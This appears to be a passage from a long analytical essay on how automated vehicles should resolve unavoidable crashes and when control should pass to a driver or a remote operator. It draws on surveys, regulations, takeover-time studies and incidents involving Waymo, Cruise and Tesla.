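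Physical harm rated highest in critical situations, at 4.61, and social status lowest, at 1.86. Protecting the car from damage rated 3.80 in ordinary situations but only 2.01 in critical ones, and the rating for the legality of the car's action fell from 3.07 to 2.42. Gros and colleagues therefore suggest that the weights may need to change with the danger. The Munich planner already makes a crude change of this kind when it drops comfort and journey time. But any such switch needs a threshold, and a small error in estimating the danger could make the car use the wrong weights.

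Relevance ratings also can't be used directly as weights. They show that people think both injury and delay matter, but not how many minutes of delay would justify a one-in-a-million chance of an injury. About half the participants thought the list of considerations was incomplete, and their suggestions led the researchers to add environmental harm and energy efficiency. Answers also depend on how the scenario is presented. In *Moral Attribute Elicitation for Automated Vehicles* (Gros, Kester and colleagues, 2025), people who watched 3D animations gave more importance to physical damage and vulnerability, and less to preserving the car, than people who saw flat drawings.

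Another approach leaves the planner unchanged and checks its candidate paths against the reasons of the people affected. *Assessing the Alignment of Automated Vehicle Decisions with Human Reasons* (Suryana, Rahmani and colleagues, 2025) applied this to a car behind a slow cyclist on a road where overtaking is illegal. The policymaker's reason was obeying the lane rules, the driver's was saving time, and the cyclist's was feeling safe. A formula scored four paths from 0 to 1 on each reason, averaged each score over the length of the path, and combined the scores using a weight for each person.

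With equal weights, the method ranked the overtaking path closest to the cyclist first and staying behind last. This is strange for a method meant to include the cyclist's safety. The averaging may explain part of it, because a close pass lasts only a moment, whereas following the cyclist lowers the score for as long as it continues. Small changes in the weights also switched the choice from one path to another.

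Suryana and colleagues added a factor that lowers the score when the weights are lopsided, to keep designers from ignoring anybody. For any given set of weights, the factor multiplies all four scores by the same amount, so it can't change which path is chosen unless it reduces them all to zero. It is more useful as a warning to the people choosing the weights. The method could also help a regulator see what a car has traded away. The Munich planner needed something like this. According to Suryana and colleagues, its critics Kirchmair and Paulo objected that it was unclear how its makers had chosen the principles and resolved conflicts between them.

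### Braking in the lane

A simpler rule is to brake as hard as possible and stay in the lane, whoever is in the way. The software then doesn't have to estimate what a swerve would do. Kahl (2021), in *Human Biases Preventing The Widespread Adoption Of Self-Driving Cars*, quotes an engineer who said that the answer to the trolley problem is "almost always 'slam on the brakes'". The engineer argued that the car has better information about what is directly ahead, and that braking gives more precise control than swerving. Other people can also predict what a braking car will do and get out of its way.

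In *How Should Autonomous Cars Drive?*, Meder, Fleischhut and colleagues (2019) ran two experiments with 1,638 people to test whether the public would accept such a default. In the first, a pedestrian suddenly appeared in front of a car. If the car braked in its lane, it had a 20%, 50% or 80% chance of hitting the pedestrian. If it swerved, its chance of hitting a bystander on the pavement was either 50% or unknown.

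People were more willing to swerve as the danger to the pedestrian rose, but they still found staying in the lane more acceptable when staying and swerving each carried a 50% chance of hitting someone. Lab Manager's *To Crash or Swerve?* reports that about 70% preferred to stay when the chance of hitting the bystander was unknown. Kahl adds that people were less willing to accept swerving by a self-driving car than by a human driver.

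In the second experiment, people learned how the manoeuvre had turned out. When the car had stayed in its lane, a collision made no difference to what they thought it should have done. When it had swerved, about 40% preferred swerving if it had hit nobody, but fewer than 20% did if it had hit somebody. A manufacturer that wants to avoid blame therefore has a reason to choose braking even where swerving would be slightly safer, although being easier to defend in public doesn't make braking the right default.

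Hölzer (2025), in *Enter Technico*, also argues for braking as the default. His philosophical argument is that most people accept diverting a tram from five people towards one, but not pushing a man off a bridge to stop it, and philosophers have never agreed on why. Thomson later gave up the view that a bystander may divert the tram, and Hölzer points out that the practical equivalent would be to stop treating a swerve as an option. That conclusion seems hasty, because people can be right about a case without being able to explain why. His engineering argument is better, and it depends on how uncertain the outcome of a swerve is.

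The default of braking without steering is hard to defend when the car has detected that the next lane is empty, because it would injure someone for the sake of a simple rule. A more sensible rule would let the car steer, but only into space it has confirmed is free. In the opening case, the cyclist occupies the space the car would steer into, so the car would brake and hit the pedestrian at about 24 km/h.

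### Public preferences

One proposal for choosing between such rules is to ask the public. The largest attempt was the Moral Machine, an online game in which people decided whom a self-driving car with failed brakes should kill. By 2018 it had collected about 40 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. Players generally preferred to save more people, and to save the young rather than the old, but preferences varied between countries. *Self-driving cars learn from us about who to sacrifice in a crash* (Sophos, 2018) reported, for example, that players in countries with more economic inequality were more inclined to save the well-off.

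The game shows what people choose when they must pick one of two deaths, not what they would want as a policy. Gros and colleagues point out that it never established why players spared children. Players may have thought that children have more years to lose, which supports ranking people by age, or that children are less able to get out of the way, which supports slowing down near them. In Gros and colleagues' own study, which let people say that a consideration was irrelevant, social status came last.

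Smaller studies with more careful samples also find that people don't follow one rule. Habla, Kataria and colleagues (2024), in *Should it stay, or swerve?*, gave a representative sample of 1,317 Swedes a case in which a rock falls in front of a car. The car can hit the rock and kill its passengers, or swerve and kill people on a pedestrian crossing. People sacrificed the passengers in 78% of choices. The share fell to 61% when the pedestrians had crossed where they shouldn't, and rose to 89% when the pedestrians were children. Only 20% of respondents always saved the greater number.

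Respondents' answers suggest that they were strongly reluctant to turn the car on someone outside it. The average respondent would swerve into a single pedestrian only to save about four passengers, or about six if the pedestrian was a child. If the pedestrian was to blame, saving two passengers was enough to make the respondent indifferent. But once the first pedestrian's death was part of the choice, respondents in the basic case valued one more pedestrian about the same as one more passenger. A planner that only adds up risks can't reproduce this pattern, because it treats the first person put in danger like any other.

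People's answers also change when they imagine owning the car. *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan, 2016) reports six online surveys of Americans. In the first, 76% said it was more moral for a car to sacrifice its passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. In another, people imagined riding with a family member and rated how likely they were to buy each kind of car. The median was 50 out of 100 for a car that protected its passengers at all costs and 19 for one that minimised deaths, although they wanted other people to have the second kind.

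A legal requirement might not solve this. The median likelihood of buying a car was 59 without a law requiring it to minimise deaths and 21 with one. Bonnefon and colleagues warn that such a law could cause more deaths than it prevented if it delayed the adoption of safer cars. The survey is weak evidence for that, since people were imagining a product they couldn't yet buy, and every question involved their own certain death. In real traffic, the sacrifice would usually be a small increase in an already small risk. Robotaxis also change the problem, because their passengers don't buy the car, though they can still choose which company to ride with.

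A vote would still be open to the deeper objection that majorities can prefer something unfair. If most people in a country wanted cars to spare the rich, that would be a reason not to decide the question by vote. Surveys are more useful for showing experts which considerations they have missed and which rules the public will not accept.

### Regulators

Germany has gone furthest in setting such limits by law. In 2017, a government ethics commission published 20 rules for automated driving. Rule 9 prohibits any distinction based on personal features, such as age or gender, when an accident is unavoidable. It also forbids offsetting victims against one another, but says that programming cars to reduce the number of injuries in general may be justifiable. Sophos noted that Rule 9 conflicts with the preferences people expressed in the Moral Machine.

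The German Autonomous Driving Act of 2021 turned part of this into law. A self-driving car must have an accident-avoidance system that gives the highest priority to protecting human life. If every option endangers human life, the system may not weigh people by their personal characteristics, so a manufacturer can't program a car to spare a doctor rather than a cashier.

The Act doesn't determine whether to take path A or path B, because they differ in numbers and probabilities, and nor does the 2017 code. Path A reduces the expected number of injuries, which the code may allow, but taking it could also count as offsetting one pedestrian against three other people. A rule against discrimination can exclude some of the worst weights, but it can still leave the manufacturer to choose the rest.

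The ban is also difficult to apply to personal features that affect the danger itself. A car that detects a child should predict sudden movements, and one that detects a wheelchair user should predict that the person will need longer to get clear. A sensible reading of the ban would allow the car to use these features to predict risk but not to rank the worth of people's lives, although the same line of code could affect both.

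Regulators have a good claim to make these decisions, because their rules cover pedestrians as well as buyers and because voters can replace the politicians who made them. Older legal cases are of limited help to regulators, because a court can excuse one frightened person without approving the choice as a rule for a million cars. In 1951, for example, the German lawyer Hans Welzel imagined a railway official who diverts a runaway wagon from a crowded train towards three workers, and asked whether a court should punish the official afterwards.

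### Owners

Some writers would let the owner choose the rules. In 2017, Contissa, Lagioia and Sartor proposed an "ethical knob" that an owner could turn from favouring other people, through impartiality, to favouring the passengers. Geisslinger and colleagues also think user choice is important, but they want all road users to agree on the settings. Letting owners choose is attractive because people differ about morality, and an owner who has chosen a setting can't complain that an engineer imposed it.

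But the owner's setting mostly affects people who didn't choose it. Suppose that staying in the lane puts a risk of 0.06 on a pedestrian, and steering into a parked van puts a risk of 0.04 on the owner. A car that weighs both risks equally steers into the van. If the setting counts the owner's risk double, steering into the van counts as 0.08, which is more than the pedestrian's 0.06, so the car stays in its lane. The owner avoids a risk of 0.04 by imposing a larger one on a stranger. If every owner does the same, they all face that larger risk whenever they walk.

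Letting each buyer choose a setting raises the buyers' dilemma again. An owner might reasonably set how much comfort or time to give up for other people's safety, as long as a legal minimum protects everyone else. Bonnefon and colleagues also ask whether an owner who knowingly picked a setting is to blame for the results. Manufacturers may be glad to shift that liability to owners.

### Commanders

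The same problem is more severe with weapons, since a system that intercepts missiles may have to fire before anyone can review the target. *Meaningful Human Command* (Devitt, 2023) proposes that a commander sign an "advance control directive" before sending out an autonomous system. Devitt models this on the advance care directive, in which patients record which treatments they would refuse if they could no longer speak for themselves.

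Preparing the directive would take longer than running the mission. Lawyers, engineers and the commander would replay fast decisions slowly in simulation and agree on what the system may do in each situation. The directive would then list the permitted missions and operating conditions, the commander's goals and tolerance for risk, the lines of responsibility, and what the system must record. Devitt's less controversial examples include robots that search tunnels for trapped miners.

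Devitt also notes that advance care directives have a poor record of improving the outcomes that matter, because patients' conditions change quickly and few planning conversations cover what actually happens. War is at least as unpredictable. Devitt answers that designers can limit a machine to a few functions and that the machine can't depart from what the commander authorised. But that helps only while the situation resembles the plan, and a system that can't depart from its orders becomes dangerous when the situation changes.

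The comparison with medicine is also weak because a patient signs only for their own body, while a commander signs for people who never agreed to anything. Better paperwork would not satisfy the International Committee of the Red Cross, which wants a ban on autonomous weapons that select and attack human targets, and wants humans to be able to supervise other autonomous weapons and switch them off in time.

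In *Active Trust Management for Successful Human-Robot Teaming*, Webb and Hunt (2026) doubt that designers can put the right values into robots in advance. In their example, a robot watching a building comes across a civilian who needs help to evacuate. They want the robot to pass the decision to a human teammate, under rules the team agreed before the mission. This is a good arrangement when the robot can wait, but it still relies on preset values, because somebody must decide beforehand which situations are morally serious enough to pass on and what the robot does if nobody answers.

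### Three systems that acted at once

The clearest success is a system that the US Air Force has fitted to F-16 fighters since 2014 to prevent them from flying into the ground. It compares the aircraft's projected path with a stored map of the terrain. If a crash is imminent and the pilot hasn't reacted, it rolls the wings level and pulls up hard. On a training flight over Arizona in 2016, a student passed out during a turn and the aircraft went into a steep dive. The instructor, flying nearby, radioed the student to recover, but the system pulled the aircraft up before the student could respond.

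Deferring would have been useless there, since the human was unconscious. The designers made the rule unusually easy to accept by giving priority to doing no harm and not getting in the pilot's way. The system waits until almost the last moment, and a conscious pilot can override it. But the ground doesn't move, it is mapped in advance, and pulling up normally puts nobody else at risk, so the system doesn't normally have to distribute harm between people. Its record is good evidence for fast automatic action but is little help in deciding how a system should choose between a pedestrian and a cyclist.

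In Santa Monica, the Waymo car also acted at once, with mixed results. According to Waymo, it slowed from 17 mph to 6 mph before hitting the nine-year-old, and NTSB investigators report that it stopped almost immediately afterwards. If the car had started braking at the same point and equally hard from 15 mph, the limit in the zone it had just left, it would have stopped before reaching her. (Equally hard braking over the same distance reduces the square of the speed by the same amount, here 17² − 6² = 253, which is more than 15² = 225.) This rough calculation suggests that setting the car's speed 2 mph lower would have mattered more than any choice made after she appeared.

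A planner like the one from Munich could miss this, because its average covers only the road users the car has detected. A child hidden behind a tall SUV would add nothing to the calculated risk of any path. To make such a car slow down, engineers would have to include people who might be there in the calculation, such as a possible child behind every parked car near a school. They would then have to decide how much to slow traffic for this possibility, since there is usually no child there.

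The Cruise crash in San Francisco on 2 October 2023 was a much worse failure. A human driver hit a woman crossing the road and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi braked hard but hit her, then stopped. Its software misclassified the crash as a side collision and applied the rule for that case, which was to pull over. The woman was underneath, and the robotaxi dragged her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

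Pulling over is a reasonable rule after many minor collisions, because a stopped car can cause another crash. Here the robotaxi relied on that rule because its software had the woman's location wrong. It also no longer needed to act at once after it had stopped. Waiting for a human to check the cameras would have blocked a lane, while moving risked the life of anyone under the car. Cruise later recalled 950 vehicles and changed the software so that they would stay where they were after a crash of this kind.

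## Handing control to the person in the vehicle

The Cruise robotaxi had nobody aboard who might have realised that a woman was underneath it. A Level 3 car has somebody in the driver's seat who must take over when the system alerts them. Until then that person may be reading or watching a film, so they often don't know what the car is approaching when the takeover begins.

### From the request to stable control

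Suppose the car is travelling at 100 km/h on a motorway when its sensors detect a crash blocking the lane 194 metres, or 7 seconds, ahead. The software must first detect that the situation is beyond what it can handle. If it doesn't, it won't request a takeover, and the person has no reason to look up.

The request is usually a sound, a message, a vibration or a combination of these. A message alone is easy to miss, and Zhang and colleagues found that people took over sooner after a sound or a vibration. In one experiment cited in Liang and colleagues' review, drivers talking on the phone took an average of 2.56 seconds to respond to a visual request and 2.11 seconds when a sound came with it.

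The person then has to look at the road. Holding a device or doing any task that occupies the eyes delays this. Talking has less effect. In another experiment from the review, a phone conversation increased young drivers' average takeover time in light traffic from 2.58 to 2.76 seconds.

Drivers return their hands and feet to the controls largely by reflex. Two of the studies that Liang and colleagues reviewed found that the time this took hardly changed from one situation to another. Hands on the wheel are therefore poor evidence that the driver has understood the situation, and a car that handed over control as soon as it sensed them would often do so too early.

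Drivers take longer to understand a scene when there is more in it. The young drivers who took 2.58 seconds in light traffic took 3.52 seconds in heavy traffic, even without a phone conversation. To get round the crash, they had to check whether the next lane was free. A driver who doesn't check may hit another car while steering round the crash.

Takeover time ends at the driver's first deliberate input, which researchers commonly define as turning the wheel by more than 2 degrees or pressing the brake pedal more than 10% of the way. After that, the driver still has to slow down or change lanes and then steady the car. Drivers with very little time tend to act quickly but overreact, so a dangerous takeover can have a short takeover time.

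### How long drivers take

The overall mean is 2.72 seconds, but the averages that Zhang and colleagues collected range from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. These are group averages, so individuals must vary even more. The slowest group received a request with a 60-second countdown and had no reason to hurry. In one of the faster experiments, people braked for a bright red stop sign after 0.87 seconds. The range therefore reflects how quickly people chose to respond as well as how quickly they could, and Zhang and colleagues want future experiments to separate the two.

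People also take over more slowly when they have more time. Zhang and colleagues summarise an earlier review by Eriksson and Stanton, which gives the mean takeover time for the four most common time budgets. Subtracting the mean takeover time from the time budget gives the time left for the manoeuvre.

| Time budget | Mean takeover time | Time left |
|---|---|---|
| 3 s | 1.14 s | 1.86 s |
| 4 s | 2.05 s | 1.95 s |
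| 6 s | 2.69 s | 3.31 s |
| 7 s | 3.04 s | 3.96 s |

A car travelling at 100 km/h and braking at 8 metres per second squared needs 48 metres to stop, a distance it would cover in 1.7 seconds at full speed. A 3-second budget therefore leaves the driver 1.3 seconds to start braking. An average driver could just stop in time, but a slightly slower one would hit the obstacle. The average driver gains almost nothing from having 4 seconds instead of 3, although this comparison is rough because the figures come from different experiments.

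Some drivers also take much longer than the median to take over. On the log-normal curve used earlier for the deferral rule, the median is 2.4 seconds, but one driver in twenty needs more than 5.3 seconds and one in a hundred needs more than 7.4. Zhang and colleagues found that takeover times vary more when their mean is higher. Older drivers who were reading averaged 4.33 seconds, with a standard deviation of 1.84, while people who were watching a video and received a visual and vibrating request averaged 1.88 seconds, with a standard deviation of 0.80. A situation that slows the average driver by two seconds may therefore slow the slowest drivers by far more.

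Nearly all of these measurements come from driving simulators. The main evidence from real roads is 1,143 takeovers that four manufacturers reported. The manufacturers' mean times ranged from 0.83 to 3.10 seconds. Liang and colleagues calculate an overall average of 1.14 seconds, less than half the figure from the experiments.

The comparison doesn't show that simulators make people look slow, because the people in the manufacturers' cars were probably test drivers, whose job is to watch the road. Simulator volunteers have an advantage too. They know that a request is coming, and Zhang and colleagues found that people respond faster once they have been through one takeover in the same experiment. An owner who hasn't had a request for three months has neither advantage, so both averages may be too low for that person.

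### Adapting the time budget to the driver

Earlier reviewers tried to find a single takeover time that would suit every driver. One review concluded that less than 7 seconds was not enough for a fully distracted driver, and another that 10 seconds seemed adequate. Mercedes-Benz gives drivers 10 seconds to take control on the road.

Liang and colleagues reviewed 100 articles and concluded that no fixed amount of time for taking over suits everyone. Outcomes improve as drivers get more time than they need, then level off, and get worse when the time is needlessly long. Drivers given too little time brake and steer violently, while those given too much may go back to what they were doing. In one experiment, drivers preferred 7 seconds, and those who had 9 seconds paid more attention to their other task.

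Their alternative is to predict the driver's takeover time and add a buffer, which is the time left after the driver's first deliberate input. The buffer gives the driver time to complete the manoeuvre, plus a margin to keep them from feeling rushed. With a 5-second buffer, a driver likely to respond in 2 seconds gets 7 seconds, and one likely to need 5 gets 10. At 100 km/h, the car would have to signal the slower driver to take over 278 metres before the obstacle, compared with 194 metres for the faster driver.

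Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2025), in *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition*, tried to find the best buffer. They put 57 people in a simulator on a motorway at 100 km/h and gave them a memory task to do while the car drove. Seven seconds before it would reach a crashed vehicle, the car beeped three times and displayed "Please Take Over!" Each person did this nine times, across three levels of traffic and three levels of memory-task difficulty. The safest and most comfortable takeovers had buffers of about 5 to 6 seconds.

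This evidence for a 5-second buffer is weaker than it seems. Every request gave 7 seconds' notice, so the buffer was 7 seconds minus the person's takeover time. People with a buffer of 5 to 6 seconds had taken over within 1 to 2 seconds, and they may have done well because they were alert. To show that the extra time itself helped, the researchers would have to vary the notice given to equally fast drivers. They did ask people how much more or less time they would have liked, and the preferred buffer stayed fairly stable across traffic levels and memory tasks.

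More worryingly, the memory task brought people closer to a collision but made no significant difference to whether they thought they had enough time. A car therefore can't rely on distracted drivers to report that they need an earlier request to take over. It would have to predict this by monitoring them, and a wrong prediction would leave the slowest people with the least margin.

### Whether a hurried human chooses better

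Deferring also requires the person to choose better than the machine would, and most of the evidence on hurried moral choices is discouraging. *Human decision-making biases in the moral dilemmas of autonomous vehicles* (Frank, Chrysochou and colleagues, 2019) reports the largest set of experiments, seven studies using pictures adapted from the Moral Machine. Participants decided whether a self-driving car should kill a pedestrian or its passenger. In the studies that varied time pressure, some participants had 5 seconds to decide and others had 30 or 60. The researchers also told people to imagine being the passenger, the pedestrian or an observer.

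In the first study, with 807 Americans, 21.5% of hurried participants sacrificed the pedestrian, compared with 36.5% of those with more time. In the second study, the car was heading for a barrier by default instead of the pedestrian. The results hardly changed, so people were not just leaving the car on its course.

The third study put two passengers in the car. Among people who imagined being the pedestrian, only 4.3% of the hurried group sacrificed the pedestrian to save the passengers, compared with 60% of the unhurried group. The difference is very large, but each group had only about 50 people. In the fourth study, making one of the passengers a child had no clear effect.

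The fifth and sixth studies didn't vary time pressure. In the fifth, moving the passenger from the front seat to the back more than doubled the odds that participants would sacrifice the pedestrian, even though the car had no steering wheel. People seem to hold whoever sits in the driver's seat partly responsible for what the car does. In the sixth, a pedestrian crossed against a red light, but participants may have thought the light was for the car.

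In the last study, 128 people in a Danish laboratory each made 84 decisions. As observers, they sacrificed pedestrians in 39% of choices when hurried and 50% when not. The effect of time pressure was smaller than it had been online, where the researchers had removed slow answers from the hurried group and fast answers from the unhurried one. This removed a quarter of the sample in the first study, so the remaining groups may have differed in ways other than time pressure. The laboratory study excluded nobody, so its smaller effect is more reliable.

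These results undermine one reason for asking a human, which is to get that person's considered judgement. They don't prove that hurried choices are worse. A quick refusal to run over somebody on a crossing may express a real conviction, and a person with a minute to think may just find an excuse to drop it. The person in the car is also a poor representative of everyone else. In the laboratory, hurried participants sacrificed the pedestrian in 55% of choices when they imagined being the passenger and in 32% when they imagined being the pedestrian.

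Driving is much harder than choosing a picture, and a person who takes over at the last moment may steer the car into people it would have missed. In *Ethical Decision Making Under Time Pressure*, 61 people watched videos of an automated car and could move it into the left lane. Five pedestrians appeared one, two or three seconds before impact, either in the car's path or in the other lane, and half the time there was a single pedestrian in the lane opposite them. Participants generally avoided the group, but they were more likely to steer into it from the other lane when they had one second than when they had two or three.

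In *Ethical Decision Making Behind the Wheel*, Samuel, Yahoodik and colleagues (2020) gave 32 drivers in a realistic simulator 2 seconds to react when five pedestrians emerged from fog in front of a car going too fast to stop. Half of the drivers had one pedestrian to their left, and 43% of this group steered left to spare the five. The other half had an empty left lane, yet 6 of these 16 drivers still hit the five pedestrians, which was clearly the wrong outcome. Eye-movement recordings suggest that many of these drivers stared ahead and never looked for a way out.

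Samuel and colleagues compare the 43% with an earlier virtual-reality experiment in which people had 4 seconds to choose and 89% sacrificed one person to save five. But the earlier participants were pulling a railway switch, so the experiments differed in more than the time allowed.

*Using Virtual Reality to Assess Ethical Decisions in Road Traffic Scenarios* (Sütfeld, Gast and colleagues, 2017) provides a better comparison because it varied the decision time within one task. In the experiment, 105 people chose between two lanes containing objects, animals or humans. When one lane was empty, people hit the obstacle in the other in 2.8% of trials with 4 seconds to decide and in 12% with 1 second. Random key presses would still avoid the obstacle half the time, so a 12% error rate would mean that about a quarter of the hurried choices were effectively random. Choices between occupied lanes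 were also less consistent when people had less time.

Habit can also look like a moral choice. In *Decision Making in Driving Moral Dilemmas* (Wang, Miller and Zhang, 2025), 31 students drove a simulator towards an oncoming bus and truck. Two seconds before impact, the rear vehicle pulled out into the student's lane. The students saw both vehicles for 4, 5 or 7 seconds before impact, so their time to study the scene varied but their time to react stayed the same. The share who spared the bus, which could hold more people, was 44%, 74% and 61% respectively.

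Looking for longer seems to have helped up to a point, but the direction of the swerve mattered more. Students spared the bus in 80% of cases when that meant steering right and 40% when it meant steering left. Overall, they steered right about twice as often as left, which people who drive on the right might do by habit. They also couldn't brake, which most drivers would try first, because the simulator's brakes were disabled.

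All of these experiments probably overestimate how well people would take over from an autonomous vehicle. The participants were already watching the road or the screen when the danger appeared, except that Samuel and colleagues' simulator briefly blacked out to imitate glancing away. Someone watching a film would spend much of the same 2 seconds looking up.

### The ten-second rule

International rules for Level 3 cars already allow for drivers who are slow to take over. UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 157* governs the approval of automated lane keeping systems, which do the driving on motorways and similar roads. After issuing a takeover request, the system keeps driving. If the driver doesn't respond, it starts a manoeuvre to reach a minimal risk condition. It normally waits at least ten seconds after the request before doing so, but it can start earlier if there is a severe failure.

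UNECE also requires the car's built-in screens to stop showing anything unrelated to driving as soon as the car issues a takeover request. This doesn't stop the driver from using a phone, and handheld devices are among the things that most delay drivers in taking over.

On the log-normal curve, fewer than 2 in 1,000 drivers would fail to respond within ten seconds. But the curve doesn't describe people who have fallen asleep or fainted, whose only protection is the manoeuvre at the end. If the ten seconds should also include a buffer of 5 to 6 seconds, drivers have only 4 to 5 seconds to respond, and on the same curve between 7% and 15% would need longer.

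The regulation came into force in January 2021 and has 57 parties, according to the United Nations treaty record. It originally covered driving at up to 60 km/h, which in practice meant traffic jams. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules, the main changes in the version that has applied since January 2023 are a limit of 130 km/h, automatic lane changes, and new provisions on minimal risk manoeuvres and on responding to emergency vehicles. Regulators have also been adjusting it to fit Regulation No. 185, the new rules for automated driving systems that they adopted in June 2026.

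A car covers 167 metres in ten seconds at 60 km/h and 361 metres at 130 km/h. It can give ten seconds' warning of a motorway exit on its map, but often not of a person on the road beyond a bend. A ten-second warning therefore works only for limits that the car can foresee, and the system has to deal with sudden dangers itself. Under the German ethics code of 2017, designers should likewise avoid abrupt handovers in emergencies.

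### Two failures on the road

Level 2 systems lack this protection because the human is supposed to supervise throughout. In June 2022, the US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, described 16 crashes in which Teslas using the driver-assistance system Autopilot hit stationary emergency or road-maintenance vehicles. On average, Autopilot gave up control less than one second before impact.

Very few drivers could use such a handover to avoid a crash. Even on the faster curve for urgent situations, only about 7% would begin to brake or steer within a second, and the car would still need time to slow down. A crash record could accurately show that the human was in control at the moment of impact, even though most drivers would not have had time to respond.

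But the release probably didn't cause most of these crashes. In the crashes with video, NHTSA found that the scene ahead would have been visible for an average of about 8 seconds. In the 11 crashes with enough data, no driver took evasive action between 5 and 2 seconds before impact. The software had not treated the parked vehicles as beyond its limits. The drivers were meant to catch such mistakes and had about as much time as the simulator studies recommend, but nothing prompted them to use it. An earlier release would have helped only if something had also drawn their attention to the road.

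A driver can also take control from the system, as happened in Katy, Texas, on 19 June 2026. According to the preliminary account in NTSB's *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (2026), the driver had engaged Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), a Level 2 system, on a residential street with a 30 mph limit, then overrode it by pressing the accelerator all the way down. The street ended at a junction where cars had to turn right, but the Tesla went straight on and hit a house at more than 70 mph, killing a woman inside. The driver had told police that the self-driving software was on, Fortune (2026) reported.

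The Next Web's *The driver who crashed a Tesla into a Texas home* treats the driver as the cause, though the NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause. The article also reports that the driver told police he had passed out. Investigators haven't confirmed this, but it points to a weakness in any pedal override, because a car can't tell from the pedal alone whether the person pressing it is conscious. The system in the F-16 is designed for the possibility that the pilot is unconscious.

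An override also lets a person cause harm that the machine would have avoided, as the participants who veered into the five pedestrians did. One remedy is to make some overrides easier than others. Braking could always work at once, while the car could block full acceleration towards the end of a street. But somebody stuck on a railway crossing may need full acceleration, and the software would have to recognise that exception.

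### Reasons to keep a human able to take over

Despite these results, the best argument for keeping the steering wheel is that people and software make different mistakes. People in these experiments were slow, distracted and clumsy, but they seldom misunderstood what they saw once they had a few seconds to look. Software reacts quickly but can be badly wrong about what is there, as the Cruise robotaxi was about the woman underneath it. A person who is less reliable than the software overall can still be useful if they tend to be right when the software is wrong.

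The experiments support this when there is enough time. With 4 seconds to decide, Sütfeld and colleagues' participants took the empty lane in 97% of trials. Samuel and colleagues, who are sceptical of human choices at 2 seconds, thought drivers with 4 seconds could confidently be left to decide. Drivers need those 4 seconds after they have looked up and understood the scene, so the car would have to ask perhaps 7 to 10 seconds ahead. Many problems allow that much time, such as an officer directing traffic or an object the software can't identify. If the car slows down while it waits, there is little harm in the driver never answering.

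The argument doesn't cover mistakes that the software fails to detect, because the software requests a takeover only when it detects that it needs help. The Cruise software misclassified the crash and had a rule for what to do next, so nothing triggered a request. To catch such mistakes, a person has to be able to step in without a request. Someone who is free to watch a film won't do this reliably as the vehicle approaches a hazard, since the Autopilot crashes suggest that even drivers who are supposed to be watching don't.

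A collision is different because it gets everybody's attention. A passenger in the Cruise robotaxi would have felt the impact and might have heard the woman or seen bystanders waving. If the car had stood still for a few seconds before trying to pull over, a button to keep it there would have been enough, and the passenger wouldn't have needed to steer or weigh one life against another.

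## Asking a remote human operator

When a driverless car has nobody aboard to press such a button, it has to get any human decision over a mobile network from a remote operator, who may be on another continent. In remote assistance, as after the Santa Monica crash, the operator only advises the car. In remote driving, the operator steers, brakes and accelerates. If the connection fails, a car waiting for advice is still controlled by its own software, but a remotely driven car loses its driver.

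Much of the public information about these desks comes from an inquiry by Edward Markey, a US senator. In February 2026 he sent questions to seven companies: Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox. *Remote Back Seat Operators* (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026) presented the findings in March. Six of the companies said their remote staff advise vehicles but don't drive them, while Tesla said its staff may also drive. In *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, Interiano (2026) compares the people who help Aurora's driverless trucks to the dispatchers who advise human truck drivers.

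### One request, step by step

Motional's letter to Markey gives the clearest example of a request. A robotaxi reaches a pick-up area with unusual traffic controls that its software can't interpret. It stops and contacts an agent in Las Vegas, who can see through its exterior cameras and sensors. The car also sends its own plan. The agent approves the plan or suggests another, such as two lane changes to get round a blocked lane. The car then checks its surroundings again and proceeds only if it finds the manoeuvre safe. If an object is in the way, the car stays put whatever the agent suggested. If the agent can't solve the problem, the car remains stopped and Motional may send somebody to fetch it.

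Waymo's cars can send a request to a remote agent without stopping first. They do so whenever more context might help, even if the software is confident enough to proceed, and they keep making their own decisions while they wait. According to Waymo's letter, the software resolves the vast majority of requests before an agent answers. When an agent answers, the exchange takes "a matter of seconds" on average. Requests range from checking whether a car is clean to suggesting a path around an obstacle. In one example, the car delayed following a suggested path because a cyclist was about to cross it.

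Waymo's agents don't watch the cars between requests. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) explains that they respond only when a car contacts them. Remote assistance can therefore fail in the same way as a takeover request, because software that makes an error with high confidence may never send a request.

### Network delay, human delay and queues

Markey's office asked each company how long a signal takes to travel between the vehicle and the remote operator. The table shows how far a car moving at 50 km/h would go in that time.

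| Connection | Usual one-way delay | Distance at 50 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| Motional, agent to car | 80 ms | 1.1 m |
| May Mobility | 100–140 ms | 1.4–1.9 m |
| Waymo, agents in the US | 150 ms | 2.1 m |
| Nuro | 200 ms | 2.8 m |
| Waymo, agents in the Philippines | 250 ms | 3.5 m |
| Motional, car to agent | 300 ms | 4.2 m |

The worst delays were 333 milliseconds at Zoox and 500 milliseconds at May Mobility. Aurora and Tesla gave no figures, which is a more serious omission for Tesla because its staff can drive the cars remotely.

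Video takes time to reach a remote driver, and the driver's command takes time to reach the car. With Motional's delays, a car at 50 km/h would travel more than 5 metres in that time, not counting the distance it covers while the driver reacts. Markey's office cites research suggesting that a 300-millisecond delay can make remote driving dangerous, but the office found no research or federal standard that sets a similar threshold for remote assistance.

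For remote assistance, the agent's thinking time matters far more than the network delay. Suppose an agent takes 5 seconds to look at the pictures and answer. A car at 50 km/h travels 69 metres in that time. Moving the agent from the Philippines to Arizona would save 0.2 seconds on the round trip, or under 3 metres, and no distance if the car has already stopped. The senator's objection to overseas staff is stronger when it concerns their knowledge. About half of Waymo's agents work in the Philippines, where they must hold a Philippine driving licence but not an American one. Waymo replies that it trains them in the road rules of the places where its cars drive, and leaves collisions and other complex events to a team in the United States.

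Queues could cause much longer delays. Waymo had about 70 agents on duty worldwide at any time for some 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. That is plenty if requests are short and spread out. But suppose a power cut disables the traffic lights in part of a city, 300 cars ask for help at once, and each answer takes 30 seconds. Even with all 70 agents helping, the last car would wait about two and a half minutes for its answer. Zoox told Markey that it monitors how busy its agents are and can take robotaxis out of service if there aren't enough agents. This helps when demand builds gradually, but less when 300 cars have already stopped.

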